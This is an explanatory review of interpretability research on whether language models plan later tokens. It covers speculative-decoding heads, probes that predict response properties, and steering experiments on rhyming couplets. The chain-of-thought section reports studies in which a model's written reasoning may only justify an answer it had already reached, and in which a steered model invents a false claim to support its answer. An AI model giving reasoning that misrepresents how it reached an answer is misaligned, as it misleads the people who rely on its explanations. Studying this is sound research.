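Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains successful future-token probes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many features, on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each feature, they measured how much removing it changed later predictions compared with the next-token prediction. They then checked whether linear maps trained to predict later tokens of the Pile relied on the features that mattered mainly for later predictions. Up to five tokens ahead, the correlation was negative, meaning the maps relied less on those features.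 Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs over planning.

The result suggests that pre-caching isn't the main source of a corpus probe's success. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the maps learned to predict the corpus text, so a feature that encoded the model's choice of a later word would help them only where the writer had made the same choice. A feature can also affect many later predictions without identifying any one word. For example, an open bracket affects the prediction of every token until it closes, but doesn't determine which token comes five places later.

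## What changes when multi-token prediction heads are trained on the model's own text?

Multi-token prediction heads are future-token probes built to speed up generation. Developers attach these small networks to a language model to guess several tokens ahead, and check each guess against the model's own output. The heads guess better after training on text that the model wrote, but in the published comparisons that leave the model unchanged, the gain is modest, at about 4% to 10% more tokens per run of the model.

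### Draft, verify and accept

*Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) introduced the basic procedure. In its example, the model and two extra heads predict that the next three tokens are "in", "the" and "bus". The model then processes these predictions in a single run and computes its own top choice at each position. The first two choices match, but the top choice at the third position is "car", so the system keeps "in the", discards "bus" and repeats the procedure from there.

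One run can check several tokens because a transformer computes all positions of a given text in parallel, as it does under teacher forcing. As long as every earlier guess has matched, the model's input is its own greedy continuation, so each check compares a guess with the greedy token $G_k$. Decoding discards everything after the first mismatch, so the final text is identical to what greedy decoding would have produced.

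Sampling needs a different rule, which *EAGLE* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adopts from earlier work. If the head gave its guess $v$ a probability of $r(v)$ and the model gives it $q(v)$, the system accepts the guess with probability $\min(1, q(v)/r(v))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, q-r)$. The resulting text follows the model's own distribution.

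The usual score is the acceptance length, the average number of tokens the system gains from each run of the model. With $K$ guesses per run, it is

$$\tau = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\text{the system accepts the first } j \text{ guesses})$$

The 1 stands for the token the model always supplies itself, although some papers, such as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), count only the accepted guesses. In *FastMTP*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that their head's first guess was accepted 81% of the time, its second 56% and its third 36%. Together with the 1, these rates give an acceptance length of 2.73. This measure is stricter than ordinary probe accuracy because a correct third guess doesn't count if the second was wrong.

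### Heads with and without the drafted tokens

The heads most like a future-token probe are those of Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*. Each one reads only the last-layer hidden state $h$ at the end of the prefix:

$$p^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_2^{(k)}(\text{SiLU}(W_1^{(k)}h) + h)\big)$$

SiLU is a simple nonlinear function, so this is a linear probe with one small extra layer.

A head of this kind predicts its target without being given the tokens in the gap before it. *Accelerating Production LLMs with Combined Token/Embedding Speculators* (Wertheimer, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrived example of the result. After "follow these steps:", the model might write "Step 1:" immediately or after one or two line breaks. "Step" could then be the most likely token at each of the next three positions taken separately, and the heads would propose "Step Step Step".

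The remedy was to give each head the tokens already chosen as well as the hidden state. On Llama 2 13B, this raised the number of tokens per run from 2.28 to 2.63, counting the best of ten candidate drafts. EAGLE's head similarly uses the token just sampled, along with the earlier hidden states, to predict the model's next hidden state, which the model's output layer then turns into a token.

The earlier A-or-B case shows how much the extra input can matter. The model samples A or B, and a head predicts whether C or D comes next. If the head receives only the hidden state at the prefix, the best it can do is give C a probability of 0.9. The system then accepts every guess after A but only a fifth of them after B, or 68% overall. If the head also receives the sampled token, it can match the model's distribution and have every guess accepted, even though the prefix's hidden state holds the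 same information as before.

### The same head, two training texts

Three teams each trained one head design twice, once on a fixed corpus and once on text generated by the model, and measured both versions on the model's greedy output. EAGLE and ReDrafter date from 2024 and are no longer current, but the 2025 result is similar in size.

| System and model | Tokens per run, corpus | Tokens per run, own text | Speed-up, corpus | Speed-up, own text |
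|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, Llama 2 Chat 7B | 3.62 | 3.75 | 2.78× | 2.88× |
| ReDrafter, Vicuna 7B, one candidate draft | 2.21 | 2.35 | 1.47× | 1.54× |
| ReDrafter, Vicuna 7B, 64 candidate drafts | 3.30 | 3.58 | 1.99× | 2.18× |
| FastMTP, MiMo-7B-RL | 2.54 | 2.73 | 1.67× | 1.81× |

The ReDrafter experiment comes closest to changing only the training target. In *Recurrent Drafter for Fast Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna greedily generate five tokens from every position in the corpus responses. They trained one head on those tokens and another on the corpus tokens, using the same corpus prefixes for both. They report a gain of about 10% from training on Vicuna's tokens, though their figures for tokens per run give between 6% and 10%, depending on the number of candidates.

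For FastMTP, Cai and colleagues had the model rewrite whole responses, which changed both the prefixes and the targets. The head could therefore train on hidden states from the model's own writing, as it would receive in use, and this may explain part of the gain. Most of the improvement over the model's original head came from further training on the corpus responses with three guesses per run, which had already raised the acceptance length from 1.83 to 2.54.

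The gap also grows with distance in their results for one, two and three guesses. Subtracting each acceptance length from the next gives survival rates of roughly 76%, 50% and 28% for the corpus-trained head, and 81%, 56% and 36% for the head trained on the model's own text. The relative advantage is about 7% for the first guess and more than a quarter for the third. A guess survives only if all the earlier ones do, so small differences at each step compound.

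EAGLE's gap is the smallest, perhaps because its head learns to imitate the model even when trained on the fixed corpus. Its loss compares the head's output with the hidden state and next-token distribution that the model computes while reading the corpus, not with the corpus token. Training on the model's own text only changes the text that the model reads when computing these targets. Li and colleagues concluded that EAGLE has "low sensitivity to training data", but their comparison is weak evidence about heads that learn from the corpus tokens themselves.

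*SpecForge* (2026) disputes that conclusion even for EAGLE's successor, *EAGLE-3* (2025), which no longer predicts hidden states. It predicts tokens directly and reads low, middle and high layers of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an EAGLE-3 head trained on regenerated responses had a longer acceptance length on every benchmark except FinanceQA, and average throughput rose by 5.3%.

Cai and colleagues trained Medusa heads on public chat data for two Vicuna models that had been fine-tuned on the same data. They used self-generated text for Vicuna 33B, whose training data was private, and for Zephyr 7B, whose later training had shifted its output away from its earlier training data. The heads trained on self-generated text had shorter acceptance lengths, but Cai and colleagues didn't test both kinds of text on the same model, so the results don't show whether the text caused the difference.

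Regeneration can also change the amount of text a head trains on. *Target Regeneration Shrinks the Gains of Draft-Training Objectives in Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that the model's responses were longer on average than the originals, so the head had more tokens to train on. It therefore adds two controls. One cuts each regenerated response to the original length, and the other keeps the full response but trains on only as many tokens as the original had. The comparisons in the table don't have such controls.

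Training on the model's own text is now common, despite the compute needed to generate it. For example, *D-REAL* (2026) had Qwen3-8B rewrite the responses to about 1.3 million prompts before training any heads.

### What the size of the gap means

A small gap suggests that the corpus and the model largely agree in that domain, but it is a poor measure of how often their actual tokens differ. As the two versions of the A-or-B case showed, a head trained on the corpus can be always right or always wrong about greedy text, depending on whether its best guess for the corpus is also the greedy token.

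Who wrote the corpus also matters. NVIDIA's documentation for its training tools warns that many public chat datasets come from other models. ShareGPT, the source of EAGLE's fixed answers, is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A comparison that uses such data is between one model's style and another's, and the gap could well be larger for human-written text.

Wertheimer and colleagues trained their heads on ordinary documents and then switched to continuations written by the model. The loss fell sharply at the switch, before the heads had had time to learn from the new text. The researchers attribute this to the task becoming "inherently easier", because the heads were now using the model's behaviour to predict more of it. This is close to scoring one probe against both corpus text and the model's own continuation, except that the training sequences also shrank from about 4,000 tokens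 to 256. Tokens per run rose from 2.41 to 2.63 over the second stage, but some of that increase may come from the additional training.

A large gap may mean that the head has learned patterns from the corpus that the model doesn't share. *Osprey* (2026) provides independent evidence that heads learn such patterns. It found that an EAGLE-3 head did well on the kind of data it had trained on and noticeably worse on other data.

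The largest gap in these studies arose for a different reason: training also changed the text the model wrote. Stern and colleagues trained heads for English-to-German translation on either human or machine translations. With the model frozen, the best average run length was 1.76 tokens for human text and 1.91 for machine text. When they trained the model together with ten prediction outputs, the figures were 2.87 and 4.95. The machine translations came from a second model with the same setup but a different random seed. Stern and colleagues expected such text to be more predictable because a machine chooses among possible translations more consistently than human translators do. Joint training taught the model to write this more uniform text, so the text its heads had to predict became easier.

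Training the model jointly with the heads also lets its hidden states adapt. Mehra and colleagues found that this consistently improved predictions of the second token over training the heads alone. The score then measures the retrained model, and it may overstate how much information about later tokens the original model's hidden states contained.

### Correct guesses without lookahead

The training text often matters less than the kind of text the model is writing. With FastMTP's self-trained head, the acceptance length ranged from 2.49 on question answering to 3.16 on mathematics. Changing the training text changed the acceptance length on any one task by 0.10 to 0.23. Cai and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are easier because their structure is more regular. That regularity makes the text more predictable and is not a sign that the model plans further ahead.

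A method that reads no hidden states can beat a trained head. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares EAGLE-3 with n-gram drafting, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what followed them. On InstructCoder, a set of code-editing tasks, n-gram drafting gained 7.27 tokens per run and EAGLE-3 gained 4.18. N-gram drafting also gained more on the science questions of GPQA (4.20 to 2.78), but less on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K (1.41 to 3.02). A long acceptance length may reflect only repetition, so researchers measuring lookahead should at least subtract what copying achieves.

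A head can also compute much of the prediction itself. *P-EAGLE* (2026) describes a head that predicts all its tokens at once, without taking the ones in between as input. Increasing the head from one layer to four raised its acceptance length on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 2.69 to 3.92. This 46% gain is several times the effect of changing the training text. The added layers belong to the head, so the improvement doesn't mean that the underlying model had computed more about its later tokens.

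This makes it hard to use acceptance length to measure how much an ordinary model already encodes about future tokens. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) concludes that ordinary models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and uses draft-and-verify scores to measure how much of it is usable. But its method adds trained components to the model, which also contribute to the scores.

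*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) adds no trained components, so no new weights can learn the task. It appends placeholder tokens to a frozen model's input and reads the model's predictions at those positions. It cites Future Lens as a reason to expect this to work. But the model runs all its layers at each placeholder, so a correct prediction may come from that computation even if the hidden state at the end of the prefix held no information about the later token.

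Verifying the heads' guesses doesn't show whether the model had chosen its later words in advance. The model computes each token from the text before it, and the system accepts a matching guess whether the token was planned or just easy to predict. With exact verification and greedy decoding, removing the heads would slow generation but not change the text.

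## Does predicting a whole response from the prompt show that the model planned it?

A probe may predict a property of a whole response from information in the prompt, even if the model has no plan. For example, a broad question tends to get a long answer, and anyone who knows the answer to a quiz question can guess what a good model will reply. Researchers take targets such as length and final answer from the model's own continuation, because a response has neither until the model has written it. This avoids the mismatch between a human writer and the model, but the prompt can still make these targets predictable without a plan.

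### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict six properties of a response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For each prompt $x$, they let the model write a response $y$ by greedy decoding and computed a property $g(y)$, such as the number of tokens. They then trained a probe $h_\theta$ to recover that value from the hidden state at layer $\ell$:

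$$h_\theta(H_x^{\ell}) \approx g(y)$$

| Task | What the model writes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | A reply to an ordinary request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | A numbered solution to a maths problem | Number of steps |
| Character choice | A sentence that adds an animal to a story | Which of four animals |
| Multiple choice | A short explanation, then an option | Option A to E |
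| Answer confidence | An analysis of a medical or science question, then an option | Whether the option is correct |
| Factual consistency | A comment on a statement, then a verdict | Whether the verdict is correct |

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each. Each probe had one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. They tried 11 widths at every layer of the model and reported test scores for the best combination. A 32-layer model has 352 such combinations, enough to inflate the best score if they used the test examples to choose it. Choosing with a separate validation set would prevent this, but they don't say whether they used theirs for that. Scores levelled off by a width of 128 units, so the results don't depend on a very large probe.

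The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones for the chat models, and less strongly for the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, though less accurately, on another dataset for the same task, such as a second collection of children's stories. Within each model family, the probes scored higher on larger models.

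The appendix complicates these results because the test data apparently includes hidden states from partway through a response. Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets by cutting responses off at random points before the key information and adding the hidden states from those points. They kept all the examples from one response in the same split. In one of their examples, the model explains that a man looking for people "would go to a populated area" and then picks the option "populated areas". A probe applied between the explanation and the choice can predict the choice largely from what the model has already written.

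However, mid-response examples can't explain all of the probes' success. Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at equal intervals through the response on the animal and answer-confidence tasks. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first outlines its response and then focuses on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer to it as context accumulates. The late rise doesn't require a plan, since each added word narrows down what can follow. The dip doesn't rule out a plan either, because attention lets later positions read the prompt's hidden states directly, so the model need not copy a plan to every position.

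### Scoring the model against an answer key

In the answer-confidence and factual-consistency tasks, the label depends on both the model's response and an outside record of the truth. This makes it a third kind of target, distinct from a corpus continuation or a feature of the model's text alone.

In one example, a model is asked what damage to the median nerve produces and chooses winging of the scapula. The correct option is ape thumb, so the label is 0. Even if the hidden state at the end of the prompt already encoded winging of the scapula, a probe that decoded it perfectly would still need anatomical information to predict the label. If an examiner corrected a mistake in the answer key, the label could change while the model's response stayed the same.

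A probe can also predict whether the model will be right by recognising that some questions are hard, without any information about which option the model will choose. The name "answer confidence" is misleading, because the target records whether the model was right, not how sure it was. Predicting errors is useful, for example in deciding when a system should look up a reference, but it is not evidence that the model had already selected its answer.

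### From a readable property to a plan

Dong and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. If a model plans its response, the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains information about the whole response.
2. Probes can predict properties of the response from that state, so the state contains such information.
3. The first token of the response doesn't settle these properties, so the information extends beyond the next token.
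4. The model has therefore planned at least part of its response.

The probing results support the claim that the state contains information about the response, but it is less clear that this information goes beyond what is needed to predict the next token. A model might begin with "The" when asked to explain something and "Yes" when asked a simple factual question. The type of request helps predict both that first word and the length of the reply. A record of the request type would therefore be a breadcrumb, even though "The" alone doesn't determine the length.

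Predicting a whole response from the prompt doesn't show that the model planned it. A model with a plan would have a hidden state that is informative about its response, but so would a model that had only understood the request. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by defining response planning to include any non-trivial prediction, so by their definition the model that counts by twos is also planning.

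They offer two further reasons to think the probes find more than simple correlations. The first is that the probes transfer between datasets, but a probe that had learned "complicated problems take more steps" would transfer just as well. The second is that most of the properties become readable only after several layers, which they take as a sign of learned computation. The position they probed weakens this argument, because a chat prompt ends with the same formatting tokens whatever the request, so the vector that enters the first layer there contains nothing about the request. That information can arrive only through attention, so even the prompt's topic would be unreadable at first and appear in later layers.

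### What the prompt gives away

A person who saw only the prompt could predict several of the six properties fairly well. For example, in one maths problem, a farmer has 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees. A reader can see that finding the total takes three operations (halve, subtract, add) and guess the number of steps in the response. The model's answer to a commonsense question is even easier to predict. If the model gets 75% of these five-option questions right, a reader who knows the answers will predict its choice 75% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

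Length also depends heavily on the request. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" usually calls for several paragraphs, while a request for a capital city calls for a sentence. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* shows how such a cue can be mistaken for planning. It used probes to predict the length of a model's written reasoning from the first hidden states of that reasoning. The probes did well on Parity, a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. But the model works through the digits one by one, so its reasoning is about as long as the list in the prompt. The predictions were unreliable on a graph task, where the length depends on the path between two points and the prompt has no such cue.

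Dong and colleagues compared their length probes with the models' own estimates. They asked each chat model to estimate its answer's length before answering, and used worked examples to get estimates from the base models. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their responses than they can report.

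The comparison favours the probes, which had trained on many prompts labelled with the model's actual response lengths. The chat models had no such feedback and had to give their estimates in tokens, a unit they rarely need to count. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt. The researchers compared the estimate with the length of a response to the original prompt, but the model might have written a different response after making an estimate. A lack of practice at counting tokens could explain the gap just as well as a plan that the model can't report.

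Of the six tasks, the animal task gives an outside reader the least help in guessing the response. After "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable", one model introduced a parrot, though nothing in the sentence suggests one. Other openings help more, since a story set at a pond favours a frog or a duck. A reader who had seen many of the model's stories would also know which animals it uses most often. Still, a high score here is harder to attribute to the prompt than a high score on commonsense questions, so the animal task is the best of the six for testing whether the model chose something in advance.

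### Swapping the state that predicted the animal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the hidden state that predicts the animal also causes it. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, used the same prompt and kept the stories with each model's four most common animals. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, so examples from mid-response can't explain its success. For Llama 3 8B, it reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Random guessing among four balanced classes would score about 0.25. Two of the Qwen3 models scored close to 0.6, and the others below 0.5.

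The causal test paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. It replaced the hidden states at every layer of the first prompt's last token with those from the second prompt, then let the model write. If those states had determined the animal, the model should have produced the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases.

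Even the successful swaps may have little to do with transferring a choice. If the swap merely disturbed the model, making it pick one of the other three common animals at random in 30% of cases, the model would produce the second prompt's animal 10% of the time. The swap also forces the new sentence to start with the second prompt's first word, which could itself change what follows.

The experiment shows that the state the probe reads doesn't control the animal by itself, but it doesn't rule out every way the model could choose the animal in advance. The swap leaves the earlier positions untouched, so the model can still attend to the original story and arrive at the original animal. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might jointly determine the animal, in which case an experiment would have to change all of them. They also note that Llama 3 8B, the only model that Dong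 and colleagues also tested, responded more to the swap than the other models did.

Their other evidence comes from the stories. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing a car. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" give no sign that the model was preparing for a fox. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires such preparation. A model could meet a weaker standard by choosing the fox early and writing a neutral lead-in, but the text could look the same if the model chose the fox only when it reached that word.

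Dong and colleagues had already left the causal question open. In their discussion section, they call the link between these representations and the generated text a primary challenge for future research. This is more cautious than their claim that models plan part of the response as soon as they read the prompt.

### Decoding the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* tries to recover the content of the next paragraph from a single point in the text. It treats planning as encoding information about likely future outputs, and counts a decoder as successful if it reconstructs future content "better than chance".

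In the project's early experiments, the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote the reference paragraphs itself. It answered about 100,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.3, and the project split the answers into roughly a million paragraphs. One decoder copied the hidden states from the blank line before a paragraph into a run with no other context, and the model generated text from there. Another mapped those hidden states to a vector that a separate text model turned into a paragraph.

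A language model judged whether each decoded paragraph was in a similar subject area to the reference paragraph. The mapping method succeeded 83% of the time and the transplant 53%. Llama succeeded 5% of the time with a blank context, 62% with the first five tokens of the reference paragraph, and 99% with the whole preceding text.

The state at the blank line therefore contains a good deal of information about the next paragraph. But the blank-context baseline has no access to the prompt or the earlier paragraphs. Someone who reads a request for a soup recipe and then an introduction to the soup will expect a list of ingredients next, without any access to the model. A state that encoded only "soup recipe, introduction finished" would therefore easily beat the baseline. Detecting lookahead would require a comparison with a predictor that is given the preceding text but not the hidden state.

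### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

If a probe can predict a model's final answer before its written reasoning begins, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model already had. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, each time after the words "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the hidden state at that colon. Cox and colleagues built it by averaging the states that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", then taking the difference between the two averages as a direction. They measured how closely each of 500 test states aligned with that direction. They also randomised which option letter meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting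 a letter.

Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for the largest Qwen model.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by false reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
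| Anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 6% | 78% | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0% | 14% | 0.998 |
| Sports | 79.6% | 87.0% | 10% | 42% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 10% | 36% | 0.778 |

An outside reader could also answer many of these questions, such as whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone contains an anachronism. The correct answers are therefore a useful baseline, and the comparison is clearest for the smallest Qwen model. That model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. If half the test sentences contained anachronisms, always predicting the correct answer would give an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on how the model's errors were distributed. The probe was therefore predicting the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which would not be possible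 from knowing the correct answers alone.

On logical deduction, by contrast, the correct answers would predict the largest Qwen model's replies better than the probe did, with an AUC of about 0.9 under the same assumption. Written reasoning generally helped the models more on this task than on the others, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer as they write.

The models sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, so the near-perfect scores on anachronisms and social norms mean that this randomness rarely changed the answer.

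An answer that a probe can predict at the colon can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing an error, every model changed more than half of its anachronism answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They take this as direct evidence that the answer existed before the reasoning. But the model runs again when it gives its answer, and can work the answer out from the question then. Gemma 2 2B changed only 2% of its logic answers when an ellipsis replaced its reasoning, although the probe at the colon had a low AUC of 0.688.

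Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the hidden states as the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one case the model supported its new answer by falsely claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction clearly affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether the state at the colon caused the original answer, because it changed only the states after the colon, including those at the answer itself. Cox and colleagues take no position on whether they edited a prior commitment. They suggest that the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", from which the answer follows.

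The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, adding the probe's direction had a negligible effect compared with a random direction.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* found a similar dependence on the task in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model trained to reason on the test tasks. On Parity, probes at the start of the reasoning were close to chance (50%). Even with one digit left to count, probes on the smaller model gave its final answer a probability of only 0.51, which rose to 0.97 once the model had counted that digit. The prompt contains every digit and so determines the answer, but the model apparently had not computed it in advance.

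Commonsense and general-knowledge questions gave an early signal, though it was mostly less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning. Even so, having Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever an early probe was very confident lowered its average accuracy across all twelve tasks by only 0.03 percentage points. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and none of the Parity problems.

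## What evidence turns a predicted continuation into an intended one?

Several teams have tested whether a model intends a later word by changing a hidden state and letting the model continue writing. Most of them studied rhyming couplets, and they disagree about how often language models plan.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same internal state causes the model both to produce a particular word or concept further ahead than the next token (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

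They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. But the model would probably write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation of Austin doesn't shape that word.

Corpus text can't be used to test either condition. Under teacher forcing, changing a hidden state may alter the probabilities the model assigns to the document's words, but the words stay the same, so the result can't show what the model itself would have written.

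The test therefore needs two continuations written by the model, one with the hidden state intact and one with it changed, although the prefix can still come from a corpus. A single unaltered continuation isn't enough, as the example of counting by twos showed.

Researchers can suppress part of the model's state to test whether the model was relying on it. They can also inject a new word into the state to test whether the model would write towards that word, but this is weaker evidence about what the model was already doing.

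### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested both conditions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how Haiku arrived at "rabbit", researchers trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline that ended the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

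They then changed these features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one changed too, since "like a" suits a rabbit better than a habit. They also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for making comparisons. This couplet therefore meets both conditions. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.

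In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The published examples vary in how well the rest of the line leads to that word. After a first line about moonlight, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads naturally to "green", though it no longer rhymes with "light". In a poem about a bot, the earlier words of "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly lead to "green". One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

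Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They don't know whether Haiku had no plan in the other poems or had one that their features didn't capture. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their case studies from those successes. The couplet shows that a model can plan a word this way, but not how often models do.

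### Steering 23 open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the rabbit experiment because Haiku's weights aren't public. For *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their target was a rhyme family, all the words that share a rhyme, such as "king" and "ring".

They collected first lines from ten rhyme families and averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines from each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they added the following vector to its hidden state at a single token:

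$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state for a family at one layer and position. Each model then wrote 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. Two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering did substantially worse. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position that gave the strongest effect for each model and pair of rhymes, so the rates are best cases.

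In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme also changed, but that alone doesn't show that the model chose them to lead up to "light".

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test for preparation. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme, then asked the same model to supply the missing word. All the models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from other families appeared. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme at a similar rate.

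The steered result is the stronger of the two. A first line about night might lead to a second line about darkness, where "light" is a likely last word even if the model never prepared for a rhyme. Steering changes the rhyme but keeps the first line, so the first line's subject can't explain why the model restores the new rhyme.

The preparation may cover only a few words. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B, parts of the network that copy information between positions, carry much of the rhyme information. Replacing only those heads' outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line.

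### A readable rhyme that the model doesn't use

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. But that word is part of the prompt and sets the rhyme, so changing its hidden state from "-ing" to "-ight" may have the same effect as changing the word itself. The model could write most of the second line without a plan, then attend to the altered word when it reaches the rhyme.

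The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme must have come from earlier positions. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using probes and interventions.

Each model completed 1,200 couplets by greedy decoding, and linear probes were trained to predict the rhyme word it wrote. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline clearly beat probes at the words that followed. The newline probe's advantage over the probe at the first generated word grew with model size in Gemma-3, from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, this advantage was indistinguishable from zero.

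For the intervention, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts such as one ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear". They replaced a hidden state in the "fright" run with the state from the same position in the "fear" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline state at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate at the newline was close to zero at every layer. Replacing the states at all layers at once gave the same picture:

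| Model | Other rhyme after replacing the last word's states | Other rhyme after replacing the newline's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The Qwen and Llama probes predicted each model's own continuation well, but replacing the state they read had almost no effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may collect information about the rhyme through attention without any later step using it.

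An effect near zero shows only that the newline state can't redirect the rhyme by itself in those models. The state may contribute, because the model can still attend to the original rhyme word, and that word may override a conflicting signal at the newline.

In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme passes from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only the rhyme information that these heads carried to the newline produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Making the same change with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

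All of these rates come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The experiment also scores only the final rhyme, so it tests forward planning but not backward planning. In one successful swap at the last word, the model continued a line about children who "laughed in bliss" with "until they all became a toy". The continuation rhymes with "joy", as intended, but its earlier words show little sign of leading up to "toy".

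### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Backward planning is easier to measure when the plan determines a single word, such as "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant".

In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the largest model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when the answer called for it. The two smallest always chose "a", and the middle sizes fell in between. In a similar task with "is" and "are", the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the answer doesn't explain their failures on that task.

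To test whether representing the coming noun influences the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen altered the features at the end of the prompt that represented that noun. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" more likely, including in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models produce "a" by default.

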